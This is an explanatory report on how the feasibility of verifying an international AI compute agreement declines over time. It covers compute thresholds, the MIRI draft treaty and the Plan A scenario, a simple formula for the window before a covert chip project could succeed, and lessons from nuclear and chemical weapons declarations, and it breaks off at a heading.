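# How the Feasibility of Verifying an International AI Agreement Declines Over Time

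## What a compute agreement would limit and what inspectors would have to show

An international AI compute agreement is a proposed type of treaty under which states would limit the computing power anyone may use to develop advanced AI, and would let one another check compliance. No such treaty exists as of December 2026. Several research groups have drafted or sketched one, mostly because they fear that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control, or that the first state to build them could dominate the rest. The drafts borrow from nuclear arms control, where each side declares what it holds and inspectors check the declaration.

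Whether inspectors could do the same for AI depends a good deal on when they start and how long they must continue. Each year factories make more AI chips, the specialized processors that run these systems, and some end up in places no inspector knows about. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less computing power, and companies publish finished models that anyone can build on. Tracking and detection may also improve, which would make verification easier.

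### Why the proposals count chips

A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called *weights*, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. *Training* adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text and other data, then post-train it for particular skills or behavior. *Inference* is using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and usually months. Running one copy takes far fewer chips, and anyone who has the weights can skip the original training.

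Both activities consume *compute*, or computing power. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers. Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia data-center chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100e as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, and a thousand would need about twelve days. Training runs rarely achieve more than about half their chips' rated speed, so the real times would be roughly double.

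That arithmetic is the basis of a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which an agreement forbids a training run or puts it under monitoring. Reaching a high threshold takes a lot of expensive hardware running steadily for weeks or months, so someone with a few chips cannot reach it in any useful time.

AI models are made with compute, data and algorithms (the methods of training). *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a University of Oxford report, argues that compute is the easiest of the three to control because it is a physical asset. A training method can be sent by email. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers whether inspectors could account for something else, such as electricity, but settles on chips because electricity has too many other uses and stored data and algorithms take up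 very little space. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also counts compute among the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing.

Chips also come from very few sources. Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China are among the handful of companies that can design them, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China are among the few that can manufacture them. The blogger Scott Alexander concludes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that Washington and Beijing could together take control of the whole supply of new chips, and he calls this step easy. He probably underestimates how hard it would be to get Chinese auditors into TSMC's plants and American ones into SMIC's, but controlling the chip supply is still a much smaller job than policing every laboratory and laptop.

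The weakness of this approach is that the drafters worry about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they limit operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Baker and colleagues concede that a rule such as "fewer than X FLOP" may not prevent the intended harm. The proxy also becomes less reliable over time, since better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

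### The two verification tasks

Baker and colleagues, three of them at the RAND research institute, describe inspections in terms of a Prover, who has to demonstrate compliance, and a Verifier, who tests the claim. The Prover, a government or a company, confidentially declares which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it has used them for. A large cluster has thousands of high-end chips, and a large use is what those chips can compute over several months. The Verifier then has two tasks.

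One is to show that the declared uses comply with the rules. Suppose a company declares that 5,000 chips spent three months training a certain model on certain data. Inspectors must first establish that the chips did this, and then that the work was allowed, for example because it stayed under the threshold or the model passed a required safety test. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check this. Inspectors could repeat part of the training on a machine that both sides trust and compare the results. They could tap the cables between chips, or use power meters to see whether the claimed work accounts for the electricity used. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips ran. Model weights and training code are among a company's most valuable secrets, so the trusted machine would have to report little more than a pass or a fail.

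The other task is to show that nobody is making large *undeclared* use of compute. Inspectors must rule out secret work on declared chips, which they can do by accounting for the chips' time. They must also rule out secret clusters, whether inside a known data center or at an undeclared site. Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction, between a declaration's *correctness* (whether what it lists is accurate) and its *completeness* (whether it leaves anything out).

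Completeness is harder to establish because inspectors would have to show that no undeclared data centers exist. They can check a declared data center by opening the racks and running tests. To rule out undeclared ones, they can only search, find nothing, and judge how likely the search was to find a hidden site if there was one. They would work from sales records, power use, satellite images, informants, interviews with staff and the findings of intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of getting caught. The whole system is therefore roughly as strong as its weakest part, and excellent monitoring of declared sites would mainly push cheating elsewhere.

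The difficulty of the two tasks changes differently over time. Checking declared sites should become easier if someone funds the work, because the obstacle described in two reports is unfinished engineering. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

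A comparable effort would not settle the search for hidden sites, because the sites that inspectors need to find keep getting smaller. Scher and colleagues think that data centers of more than 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those of around 10,000. They are unsure about those of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, the historical trend they cite, a project that needs 100,000 H100e at first would need about 11,000 after two years and about 1,200 after four, given the same time to finish. Even with no improvement in concealment, it would then be near the size at which they are unsure about detection.

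Scher and colleagues argue that a few thousand missing chips do not become less dangerous as the number of legal chips grows, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total. Their argument holds so long as the danger lies in reaching a fixed level of capability, but if it lies in gaining a lead over rivals, the share matters too.

The *baseline declaration* is the inventory that each party reports when an agreement starts. The *unaccounted stock* is the existing chips that the verifying side cannot locate, and a *covert project* is a hidden effort to build forbidden AI with them. The *verification window* is the time from the start of the agreement until such a project could succeed without anyone catching it. Baker and colleagues accept that the window closes. They think it is probably impossible to prevent violations of a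 fixed compute or capability limit indefinitely, and suggest instead using verification to monitor the most advanced AI while societies prepare defenses against abilities that will eventually spread. If preparing those defenses takes longer than expected, states could slow the erosion of verification by limiting chip manufacturing, at considerable cost.

### A halt and a rising ceiling

Two proposals are detailed enough to show what verifiers would have to achieve. Both start with a deal between the United States and China, but they differ on how to use the time it would provide.

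Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their draft, from November 2025, aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to do it safely. They expect that this might take decades. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, with a technical body beneath it, and would recruit as many other states as possible. Either of the two could veto the technical body's decisions. The central rule is a ladder of thresholds:

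| Size of training run | What the MIRI draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition, apart from carve-outs such as medical technology |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition |

The limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling that low partly as a buffer against better algorithms, and describe their numbers as guesses that need more study. The lower limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of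 many. A treaty cannot recall published weights, but it could stop people from making large improvements to the models, so the draft treats any further training of an older model as post-training.

To enforce the ladder, each party would have 120 days to gather its chips into declared facilities open to inspection, except for clusters of 16 H100e or fewer. The draft also bans research that would make models more capable, because a cap on compute alone would let progress continue through better methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programs to help. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan, and also the part that directly addresses the decline in verifiability, since it would slow the fall in the compute that a covert project needs.

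The AI Futures Project published the second proposal, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 under the subtitle "Plan A". The group is led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and earlier wrote the forecast scenario *AI 2027*. Plan A is also a scenario, told year by year through 2040, but it is meant as a recommendation. In it, the two governments act in time and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarizes its principles: prevent a sudden explosion of progress through automated research, publish what happens inside the data centers that train leading models, let several companies in several countries reach similar levels, and keep the new computing power reversible. Under the last principle, for example, each side could destroy the other's post-deal chips by remote switch if the deal collapsed.

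The agreement's main rule is a shared ceiling on AI capability that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, the two governments take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers that each side may audit. Companies continue to train and sell AI there, under the ceiling. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at roughly the level of the best human minds, and researchers spend about ten years using AI at that level to work out how to make stronger systems safe. Other countries join as observers and receive a share of the benefits.

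Plan A accepts that verification will be incomplete. It estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and it assumes that each side hides the remaining 1.5% and uses it to build the most dangerous AI it can. It calculates that the deal would still hold for more than a decade. Its ceiling rises so that the work can be finished before a hidden project catches up and before cheap hardware makes cheating easy for everyone. The MIRI draft asks much more of its inspectors, because its halt may last decades and verification would get harder over that time. MIRI would reply to Plan A that a rising ceiling brings the danger closer by design.

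### The politics in December 2026

Neither proposal is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop AI development, and they attached a staged version that begins with transparency measures. The largest shift since then came on July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

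The letter asks for the means to slow down but leaves open whether anyone should use them. IFP, a Washington think tank, found the word "pacing" vague in its August 2026 response. It proposed that governments define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and, once a company crossed that line, push its computing power and staff toward safety work or wider use of existing AI. Several of its recommendations would directly help an international agreement. A fully verifiable data center would be a trial run for checking declared compute, and better ways for intelligence agencies to monitor foreign compute would help with undeclared compute.

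IFP also urged Washington to use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments are still far from counting chips together. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, President Trump first said that sales of Nvidia chips had not come up, then said that they had. Fudan University (2026) attributed the inconsistency to American ambivalence about whether to protect a technological lead or keep a market.

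Delay makes an agreement harder to verify, because chips keep spreading whether or not anyone is negotiating. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but warned that governments could build them once they understood the stakes.

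## A simple model of how verifiability declines

To say how fast an agreement becomes harder to verify, we need a definition of "verifiable" that allows for degrees, and arms control already has one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This standard requires much less than certainty. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, points out that nobody could certify with complete confidence that no illegal nuclear weapons remain hidden anywhere in the world.

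By the same standard, an AI compute agreement is *verifiable* to the extent that the other parties would probably catch a violation large enough to matter while they could still respond. An agreement may be verifiable against a covert project with a million chips but not against one with a thousand. It can also stop being verifiable even if its text and inspectors stay the same.

Detecting a violation "in time" is a stricter condition for AI than for missiles. A state that finds illegal missiles can demand their destruction and send people to watch. But Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and a developer could keep another copy anywhere. The other parties would therefore need to catch a covert project early enough to stop it before it finished training.

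### Enforcement and political will

Whether they would then stop it is a question of *enforceability*. Ifft distinguishes between detecting illegal activity, deciding that it is illegal, and responding to it, and he regards only detection as mainly technical. He thinks the response has probably been the weakest part of past verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Research on AI agreements mostly leaves enforcement aside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) excludes it from its scope, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) ends its analysis at detection. Barnett is fairly optimistic that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI industry would also act against a cheat. That seems plausible in the first years of an agreement, but the worry could fade if nothing went wrong for a decade.

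Political willingness, meaning whether governments would accept inspections at all, is separate from verifiability, though politicians often blur the two. The chapter *The politics of verification* in Allan Krass's 1985 SIPRI book *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* describes the "adequacy" of verification as a political and subjective judgment. Krass gives the example of the Reagan administration, which maintained that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Other analysts made a strong case that such a ban would be highly verifiable, and one study concluded that many of the officials involved opposed the ban itself.

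The technical decline is worth studying separately because it may be harder to reverse than political opposition. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. The five he considers almost impossible to reverse are all technical, and they include continued algorithmic progress and the release of dangerous models. He rates a refusal to accept inspectors as reversible. But because nobody can take back a published training method, governments might become willing to accept inspectors only after verification is no longer technically feasible.

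### Building the formula

Researchers noticed the technical decline early. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips should record occasional snapshots of the models they train, so that inspectors could sample chips and check what they had been used to train. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the plan required, and that governments might never locate some of them. Shavit concluded that these chips set a minimum size for the training runs that inspectors could reliably detect.

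Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI at a given level becomes "somewhat less governable" each year, because algorithms improve, computing gets cheaper, and it may become possible to split one training run across several data centers. This trend is why the floor matters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the same passage and describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

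Neither Shavit nor Sastry and colleagues calculated when the trend would reach the floor, but the calculation is short. It needs to include only hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring declared chips and tracking newly made ones would keep working as dangerous AI gets cheaper to train, since inspectors deal with each chip individually. Those tasks do become more expensive, but more inspectors can solve that problem. By Shavit's figures, inspectors who want a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run among ten million chips must sample about 6,000 chips a year if the run takes 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and about 77,000 if it takes 10^25. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, at what they call its "enforcement breaking point", because smaller sites give searchers less to find.

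Suppose a covert project has hidden chips with a combined rated speed of S operations per second. Training uses only a fraction h of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the run lasts T seconds, the project performs S·h·T operations.

Let C be the number of operations needed to reach the forbidden capability on the day the agreement starts. As long as C is larger than S·h·T, the project cannot succeed. But researchers keep finding better methods, which divide the required compute by a factor a every year, so after t years it has fallen to C / a^t. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways of measuring such progress, by the reduction in compute needed for a fixed capability or by the increase in capability from a fixed amount of compute. The factor a is the first of these, which is the relevant measure for an agreement that forbids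 a particular capability.

The hidden stock changes too, by a factor s each year. It grows (s above 1) if smugglers add chips, and shrinks (s below 1) if inspectors find some or the hardware wears out. After t years the project can perform S·h·T·s^t operations. The verification window closes when this equals the need:

C / a^t = S·h·T·s^t

Collecting the terms that contain t on one side gives (a·s)^t = C / (S·h·T), and taking logarithms gives the length of the window in years:

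**t = ln(C / (S·h·T)) / ln(a·s)**

The numerator is the gap on the first day, and the denominator is how fast it closes. If a·s is 1 or less, the window never closes, because the hidden stock shrinks at least as fast as methods improve. If C is no larger than S·h·T on the first day, there is no window.

### An illustrative window

This example uses round numbers to show how the formula behaves. Suppose that a state hides 100,000 H100e, with a combined speed of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second. If the project uses 30% of that speed, the share that Sastry and colleagues use to estimate the cost of a training run, and trains for a year (about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds), it performs 9.4 × 10^26 operations, or roughly 10^27.

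If the forbidden capability instead needs 10^29 operations, a hundred times as many, a project starting on the first day of the agreement would need more than ten million H100e to finish within a year. If that requirement falls threefold each year and the hidden stock stays the same, the window is ln(100) / ln(3), or 4.2 years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Window |
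|---|---|
| Base case: 100,000 H100e, C = 10^29, a = 3, s = 1 | 4.2 years |
| 1,000,000 hidden H100e | 2.1 years |
| Need falls tenfold a year (a = 10) | 2.0 years |
| Need falls twofold a year (a = 2) | 6.6 years |
| Hidden stock doubles each year (s = 2) | 2.6 years |
| Hidden stock shrinks by a third each year (s = 2/3) | 6.6 years |
| Hidden stock shrinks by two thirds each year (s = 1/3) | Never closes |

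These figures give the date when the project could begin a sufficient run, so the model would be finished a year later. A longer run would not finish sooner, because when methods improve threefold a year, the earliest finish comes from a run of about eleven months. Beyond that length, the project gains more by waiting for better methods than by training longer with old ones.

Ten times as many hidden chips shorten the window by only about two years. One year of threefold algorithmic progress helps the project as much as tripling its chips, so even a large error in the chip count changes the window only modestly. The window depends on the logarithm of the hidden stock, while algorithmic progress sets how fast the whole gap closes. Halving the hidden stock would give inspectors less than eight more months, while slowing progress from threefold to twofold a year would give them almost two and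 a half more years.

Counting chips is still worthwhile, especially when research is slow. With threefold progress a year, a tenfold cut in the hidden stock adds 2.1 years to the window. The same cut adds only one year with tenfold progress, and more than three with twofold progress. An agreement that slows research therefore also gains more time from inspections. If the gap on the first day were tenfold instead of a hundredfold, a tenfold error in the count would use up the entire window.

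Keeping verification feasible through inspections alone looks very hard. With threefold annual progress, inspectors would have to eliminate two thirds of the remaining hidden chips every year, and the chips left after the early searches would presumably be the best hidden.

The result also depends heavily on *a*, whose value researchers dispute. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60, and at 60 the window in the example lasts little more than a year. The compute needed keeps falling after the window closes. At threefold a year, it falls in the example from ten million H100e to one in about fifteen years. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if, for example, one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Astral Codex Ten puts the limit earlier, when academic-grade hardware is enough, because anyone could then be hiding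 a few scattered supercomputers. Nobody knows whether training methods can improve enough to reach either point.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for detection, although the definition of verifiability depends on it. If inspectors had a 20% chance each year of finding the project, it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of staying hidden through the 4.2-year wait and the year of training. By the standard of probable detection, the agreement would still be verifiable when the formula's window closed. With a 5% chance each year, the project would stay hidden about three times in four. In practice, the yearly chance would decline as the site the project needed got smaller. A state could also leave its chips switched off in a warehouse until methods had improved enough, and so show few signs of activity until the final year.

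A search method that is good enough to find covert data centers at the start of an agreement may be useless a few years later, because the data centers can shrink. Missile silos did not shrink, so a satellite that could count them in 1975 could still count them in 1985. Krass's remark about Cold War monitoring, that "a technical problem once solved is never unsolved", therefore does not hold for compute.

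The model also omits research that a covert project could do itself. The factor a covers all algorithmic progress, as if the project received it without doing any research. This is reasonable if companies keep publishing their methods. If the agreement effectively banned algorithmic research, outside progress might almost stop, and the project would have to divide its hidden chips between experiments and the final training run. It is unclear how much this would slow the project. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, which suggests that 100,000 hidden chips could support a good deal of research. If the project spent half its chips on experiments, and these halved the compute needed for training every year, the window would close after about 7.6 years. Without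 the experiments, it would never close. The project would still need capable researchers, unless it had AI systems that could do their work. Barnett regards such systems as especially dangerous because they could produce rapid progress just by running, with no large training run for inspectors to notice.

The formula also describes a smooth decline, but a leak of model weights would cause a sudden drop. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train it. If someone stole or published a model close to the forbidden capability, a covert project might need only that 1%. In the example, the compute required would immediately fall from 10^29 operations to 10^27, which the project can already perform in a year, so the 4.2-year window would disappear.

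C is the hardest number to choose, because people disagree about which capability an agreement should forbid and how much compute it takes. Koopmanschap and Barten collected four proposals with a hard ceiling on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If progress is threefold per year, that thousandfold spread changes the length of the window by more than six years. If the project in the example started on the first day, it could reach even the highest ceiling in about a year. A run above the ceiling might not produce a dangerous model, because drafters may set the ceiling below the level they believe to be dangerous, as Scher and colleagues did, but nobody knows how large that margin is.

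Sastry and colleagues add that the decline matters less when the danger comes from a cheater gaining a lead over rivals. A cheater who wants to match or overtake the best legal models needs about as much compute as the legal developers use, and that amount rises for as long as they keep building larger models. Better methods do not reduce the compute needed to keep up, because the legal developers have them too. The formula therefore fits MIRI's proposed halt best, since a halt holds the legal frontier fixed. Under Plan A's rising ceiling, it applies fully only to dangers that do not depend on who is ahead.

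Because C is uncertain, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many for an agreement to be verifiable, and governments may pass that point without realizing it. Barnett therefore recommends that they start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, before they decide whether to restrain AI.

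## Opening declarations in past arms control and the errors they left

To estimate a verification window, inspectors would need to know how many hidden chips exist on the first day of an agreement. They would try to work this out by looking for what the opening declaration omits. Nobody has done this for AI chips, but inspectors have been checking opening declarations of nuclear and chemical weapons material for more than thirty years, with anywhere from a great deal of help to almost none.

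### How inspectors check an opening list

Nuclear safeguards have the most developed procedure for opening declarations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Such a state must report all the nuclear material its agreement covers, and the report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, according to the agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022). Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the amounts with each plant's operating records, and ask to visit sites, including some the state did not list.

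Until the early 1990s the agency mostly checked whether such lists were correct, and did less to check whether they were complete. It then discovered undeclared material in states it was already inspecting, and in 1993 it began a program to strengthen its checks on completeness. This led in 1997 to a model protocol that gives inspectors access to more places. If inspectors find no sign of diverted or undeclared material in a state that has accepted the protocol, the agency can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, though it still does not offer absolute assurance.

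A declaration can be complete and still leave out whatever the rules do not cover. South Africa did not have to list the uranium at its ore-processing plants. The MIRI draft's exemption for clusters of 16 H100e or fewer would similarly leave many chips uncounted.

After checking the list, inspectors usually have a residue that they cannot explain. The technical term is *material unaccounted for* (MUF), the gap between what the books imply and what people find when they measure:

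MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel opens the year with 100 kg, adds 800 kg and ships 790 kg. Its records imply a closing stock of 110 kg. If the operator measures only 105 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 5 kg, more than half of the 8 kg that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as roughly enough for a bomb. But the IAEA also expects a measurement error of about 1% of throughput at such plants, which is 8 kg here. A thief could therefore have taken the 5 kg, and inspectors could not tell from this balance alone.

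For items that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure means that something has gone wrong. But a stock that was never recorded creates no MUF. To check that a declaration is complete, inspectors have to reconstruct a plant's whole history and work out whether it could have made more than the state declared.

### Gaps in cooperative accounts

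South Africa gave inspectors about as much help as they could hope for. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons, which it dismantled before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and it submitted its inventory that October. Waldo Stumpf, who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, recalled in a 1995 talk that the government had offered visits "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". He still described checking that the inventory was complete as "no easy task", since the check went back twenty years or more (Stumpf, 1995).

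Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported that many records from the country's plants went back to the mid-1970s and had luckily survived. Inspectors compared production logs with electricity use and transfers between plants, and found the records consistent. But when they calculated how much uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, had entered and left the two enrichment plants, the amounts did not match at either plant.

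The trouble at the plant that made the bomb uranium came from its waste. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small stream rich in uranium-235 and a much larger stream of depleted uranium. The managers at this plant measured the enriched stream carefully but paid little attention to the depleted one. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, put the depleted uranium at about 371 tonnes, averaging 0.456% uranium-235. That is about 1,700 kg of the isotope, more than twice the roughly 750 kg in the bomb-usable product.

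The average enrichment was uncertain by 0.071 percentage points. Across 371 tonnes, that makes the estimate of uranium-235 in the product uncertain by 526 kg in either direction, at two standard deviations. The IAEA counts 25 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. South African officials said the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of the 526 kg uncertainty. Cochran inferred a gap of about 90 to 105 kg, enough for perhaps two more weapons of the simple type South Africa built.

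The inspectors reduced the discrepancy by checking records of particular operating periods and shutdowns, along with technical reports on chemical losses in the plant. In the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they judged that the plant's uranium balance was consistent and that it could have produced about as much bomb-usable uranium as South Africa had declared. This took 22 missions and almost two years. They had not yet resolved the discrepancy at the second plant, which made low-enriched reactor fuel, because they had given it lower priority. Two extra bombs would have been a significant addition to South Africa's six, but no evidence of a hidden stock has emerged since.

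A 1992 inspection weakens the case for South Africa as proof that openness works. That year, the inspectors asked to visit Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where they found a corrugated metal building that their hosts described as an air force store and workshop. They took samples and correctly reported no evidence of nuclear testing there. But Stumpf later said that in 1987 South Africa had put up an iron shed at its test site over one of two shafts drilled for a nuclear explosion, so the inspectors had apparently stood on top of the shaft. The treaty did not oblige South Africa to reveal a weapons program it had already ended, and its president announced the program only in March 1993, sixteen months after inspections began.

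The United States has even better access to its own plutonium, and no reason to deceive itself. The U.S. Department of Energy reported in *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) that the government had made or acquired 111.7 tonnes by 2009. After subtracting the 95.4 tonnes still in stock and everything used up, discarded or sent elsewhere, the department could not account for 2.4 tonnes. That is 2.1% of the total, but by the IAEA's measure it is enough for 300 bombs.

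The gap had been 2.8 tonnes in the department's first public account, which covered the years to 1994. It shrank because workers closing old plants found 0.4 tonnes of plutonium left in them. The department thinks much of the rest went out with the waste, especially before 1970, when measurements were poor. Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made bomb parts, originally recorded 333 kg of plutonium in its waste from 1954 to 1970, a figure since revised to 1,101 kg. Across all its sites, the department now estimates 9.7 tonnes in waste, against 7.8 tonnes written off in the main ledger. That 1.9-tonne difference could account for most of the missing plutonium.

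The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary estimate that 12.7 tonnes of plutonium had been discarded as waste by 2009. That is 4.9 tonnes more than the ledger shows, and the difference is twice the missing amount. If the estimate is right, some other entry, perhaps production, must also be wrong.

This matters little militarily while the United States keeps 67.7 tonnes of plutonium in its weapons and at the plant that services them. It would matter if nuclear states agreed to cut their arsenals to a few dozen bombs each, because a rival would then have to trust that 300 bombs' worth of US plutonium was in waste dumps.

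### Declarations that inspectors could not trust

In its first declaration, submitted on May 4, 1992, North Korea reported separating less than 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods, all in one operation in 1990. Albright (1994) points out in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that this is too little for even a crude bomb.

Samples contradicted North Korea's declaration within about two months. Freshly separated plutonium usually contains some plutonium-241, which slowly decays into americium-241. Separation removes any americium already there, so the amount that has built up since gives the date of separation. According to IPPNW (2023), a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, the IAEA concluded in July 1992 that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea denied it. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the country's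 plutonium and nuclear waste also did not match.

The chemistry showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. According to an account published by the United Nations, only more probing investigations could have established whether grams or kilograms were missing. North Korea refused to allow them. IAEA (1994) recorded no consultations since September 1993 and no access to the extra sites and information that the agency's board had demanded. In December 2002 the IAEA's director general was still writing to North Korea about verifying the 1992 declaration. The country left the treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006.

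The undeclared plutonium may have been enough for one or two weapons, a crucial difference for a country that claimed to have none.

Syria's chemical weapons declaration has taken even longer to correct. Syria joined the ban on chemical weapons in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. Ships had removed all of it by mid-2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban, then set up a team to resolve gaps and contradictions in the declaration. Syria amended it more than a dozen times, often after inspectors confronted officials with samples that the existing version did not account for. By the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and settled seven. After the Assad government fell that December, the OPCW reported that more than 100 further sites might have been involved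 in the program.

The remainder was deadly. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The amount used in that attack would be tiny compared with the 1,300 tonnes Syria had declared.

### How the errors grow

Russia has not published a total for its highly enriched uranium, so outsiders have to estimate it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts, puts the stock at about 680 tonnes, give or take 120. That margin of 120 tonnes would be enough for more than 4,000 bombs. The uncertainty matters little while Russia openly keeps thousands of warheads, but it would be the main difficulty in verifying deep cuts.

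| Case | Amount | Unexplained or uncertain | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, enriched uranium | About 750 kg of uranium-235 | At first up to about 105 kg (14%) | Almost two years; one plant still open |
| North Korea, plutonium | Under 0.1 kg declared | Grams or kilograms | More than ten years, never finished |
| United States, plutonium | 111.7 tonnes acquired | 2.4 tonnes (2%) | Decades; still open in 2009 |
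| Syria, chemical weapons | About 1,300 tonnes declared | 19 of 26 issues in late 2024 | More than eleven years |
| Russia, enriched uranium | About 680 tonnes in stock | 120 tonnes either way (18%) | No inspectors have checked the total |

The error seems to grow with the years for which a state lacks records. It also grows with the amount the state has produced, but only in absolute terms. The United States has lost track of far more material than South Africa did, but a much smaller share of it. North Korea, with one small working reactor, produced the least but had the largest error relative to what it had declared, because its willingness to deceive mattered more than the size of its program.

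Missing measurements seem to explain the errors better than missing years of records. Rocky Flats is the best evidence, because the plant and its owner stayed the same while the measurements improved. The large corrections there all fall before 1971, and the US Department of Energy has left its waste figures for later years unchanged. The corrections go in both directions, since the old records overstated the plutonium in waste for 1967 and 1968. South Africa had plenty of records but still ended up with a discrepancy, because nobody had properly measured the depleted uranium. The missing measurements tend to be of material the owner thought worthless at the time.

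Five cases are too few to settle the question, and they are not quite comparable. The American figure is a discrepancy in the government's own records, while the Russian figure is the margin of error in an outside estimate.

For an AI agreement that forbids a fixed capability, the absolute error matters, not the percentage. If inspectors could not account for 1% of a stock of one million H100e, 10,000 would be unexplained. With a stock of ten million, the same 1% would be 100,000, which is the size of the hidden stock in the earlier example of a 4.2-year window. The same percentage error therefore becomes a larger problem each year that the world's stock grows.

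Plan A's assumption that two rival governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips is also ambitious by this record, since the United States can account for about 97.9% of its own plutonium.

### Why chips are easier to count

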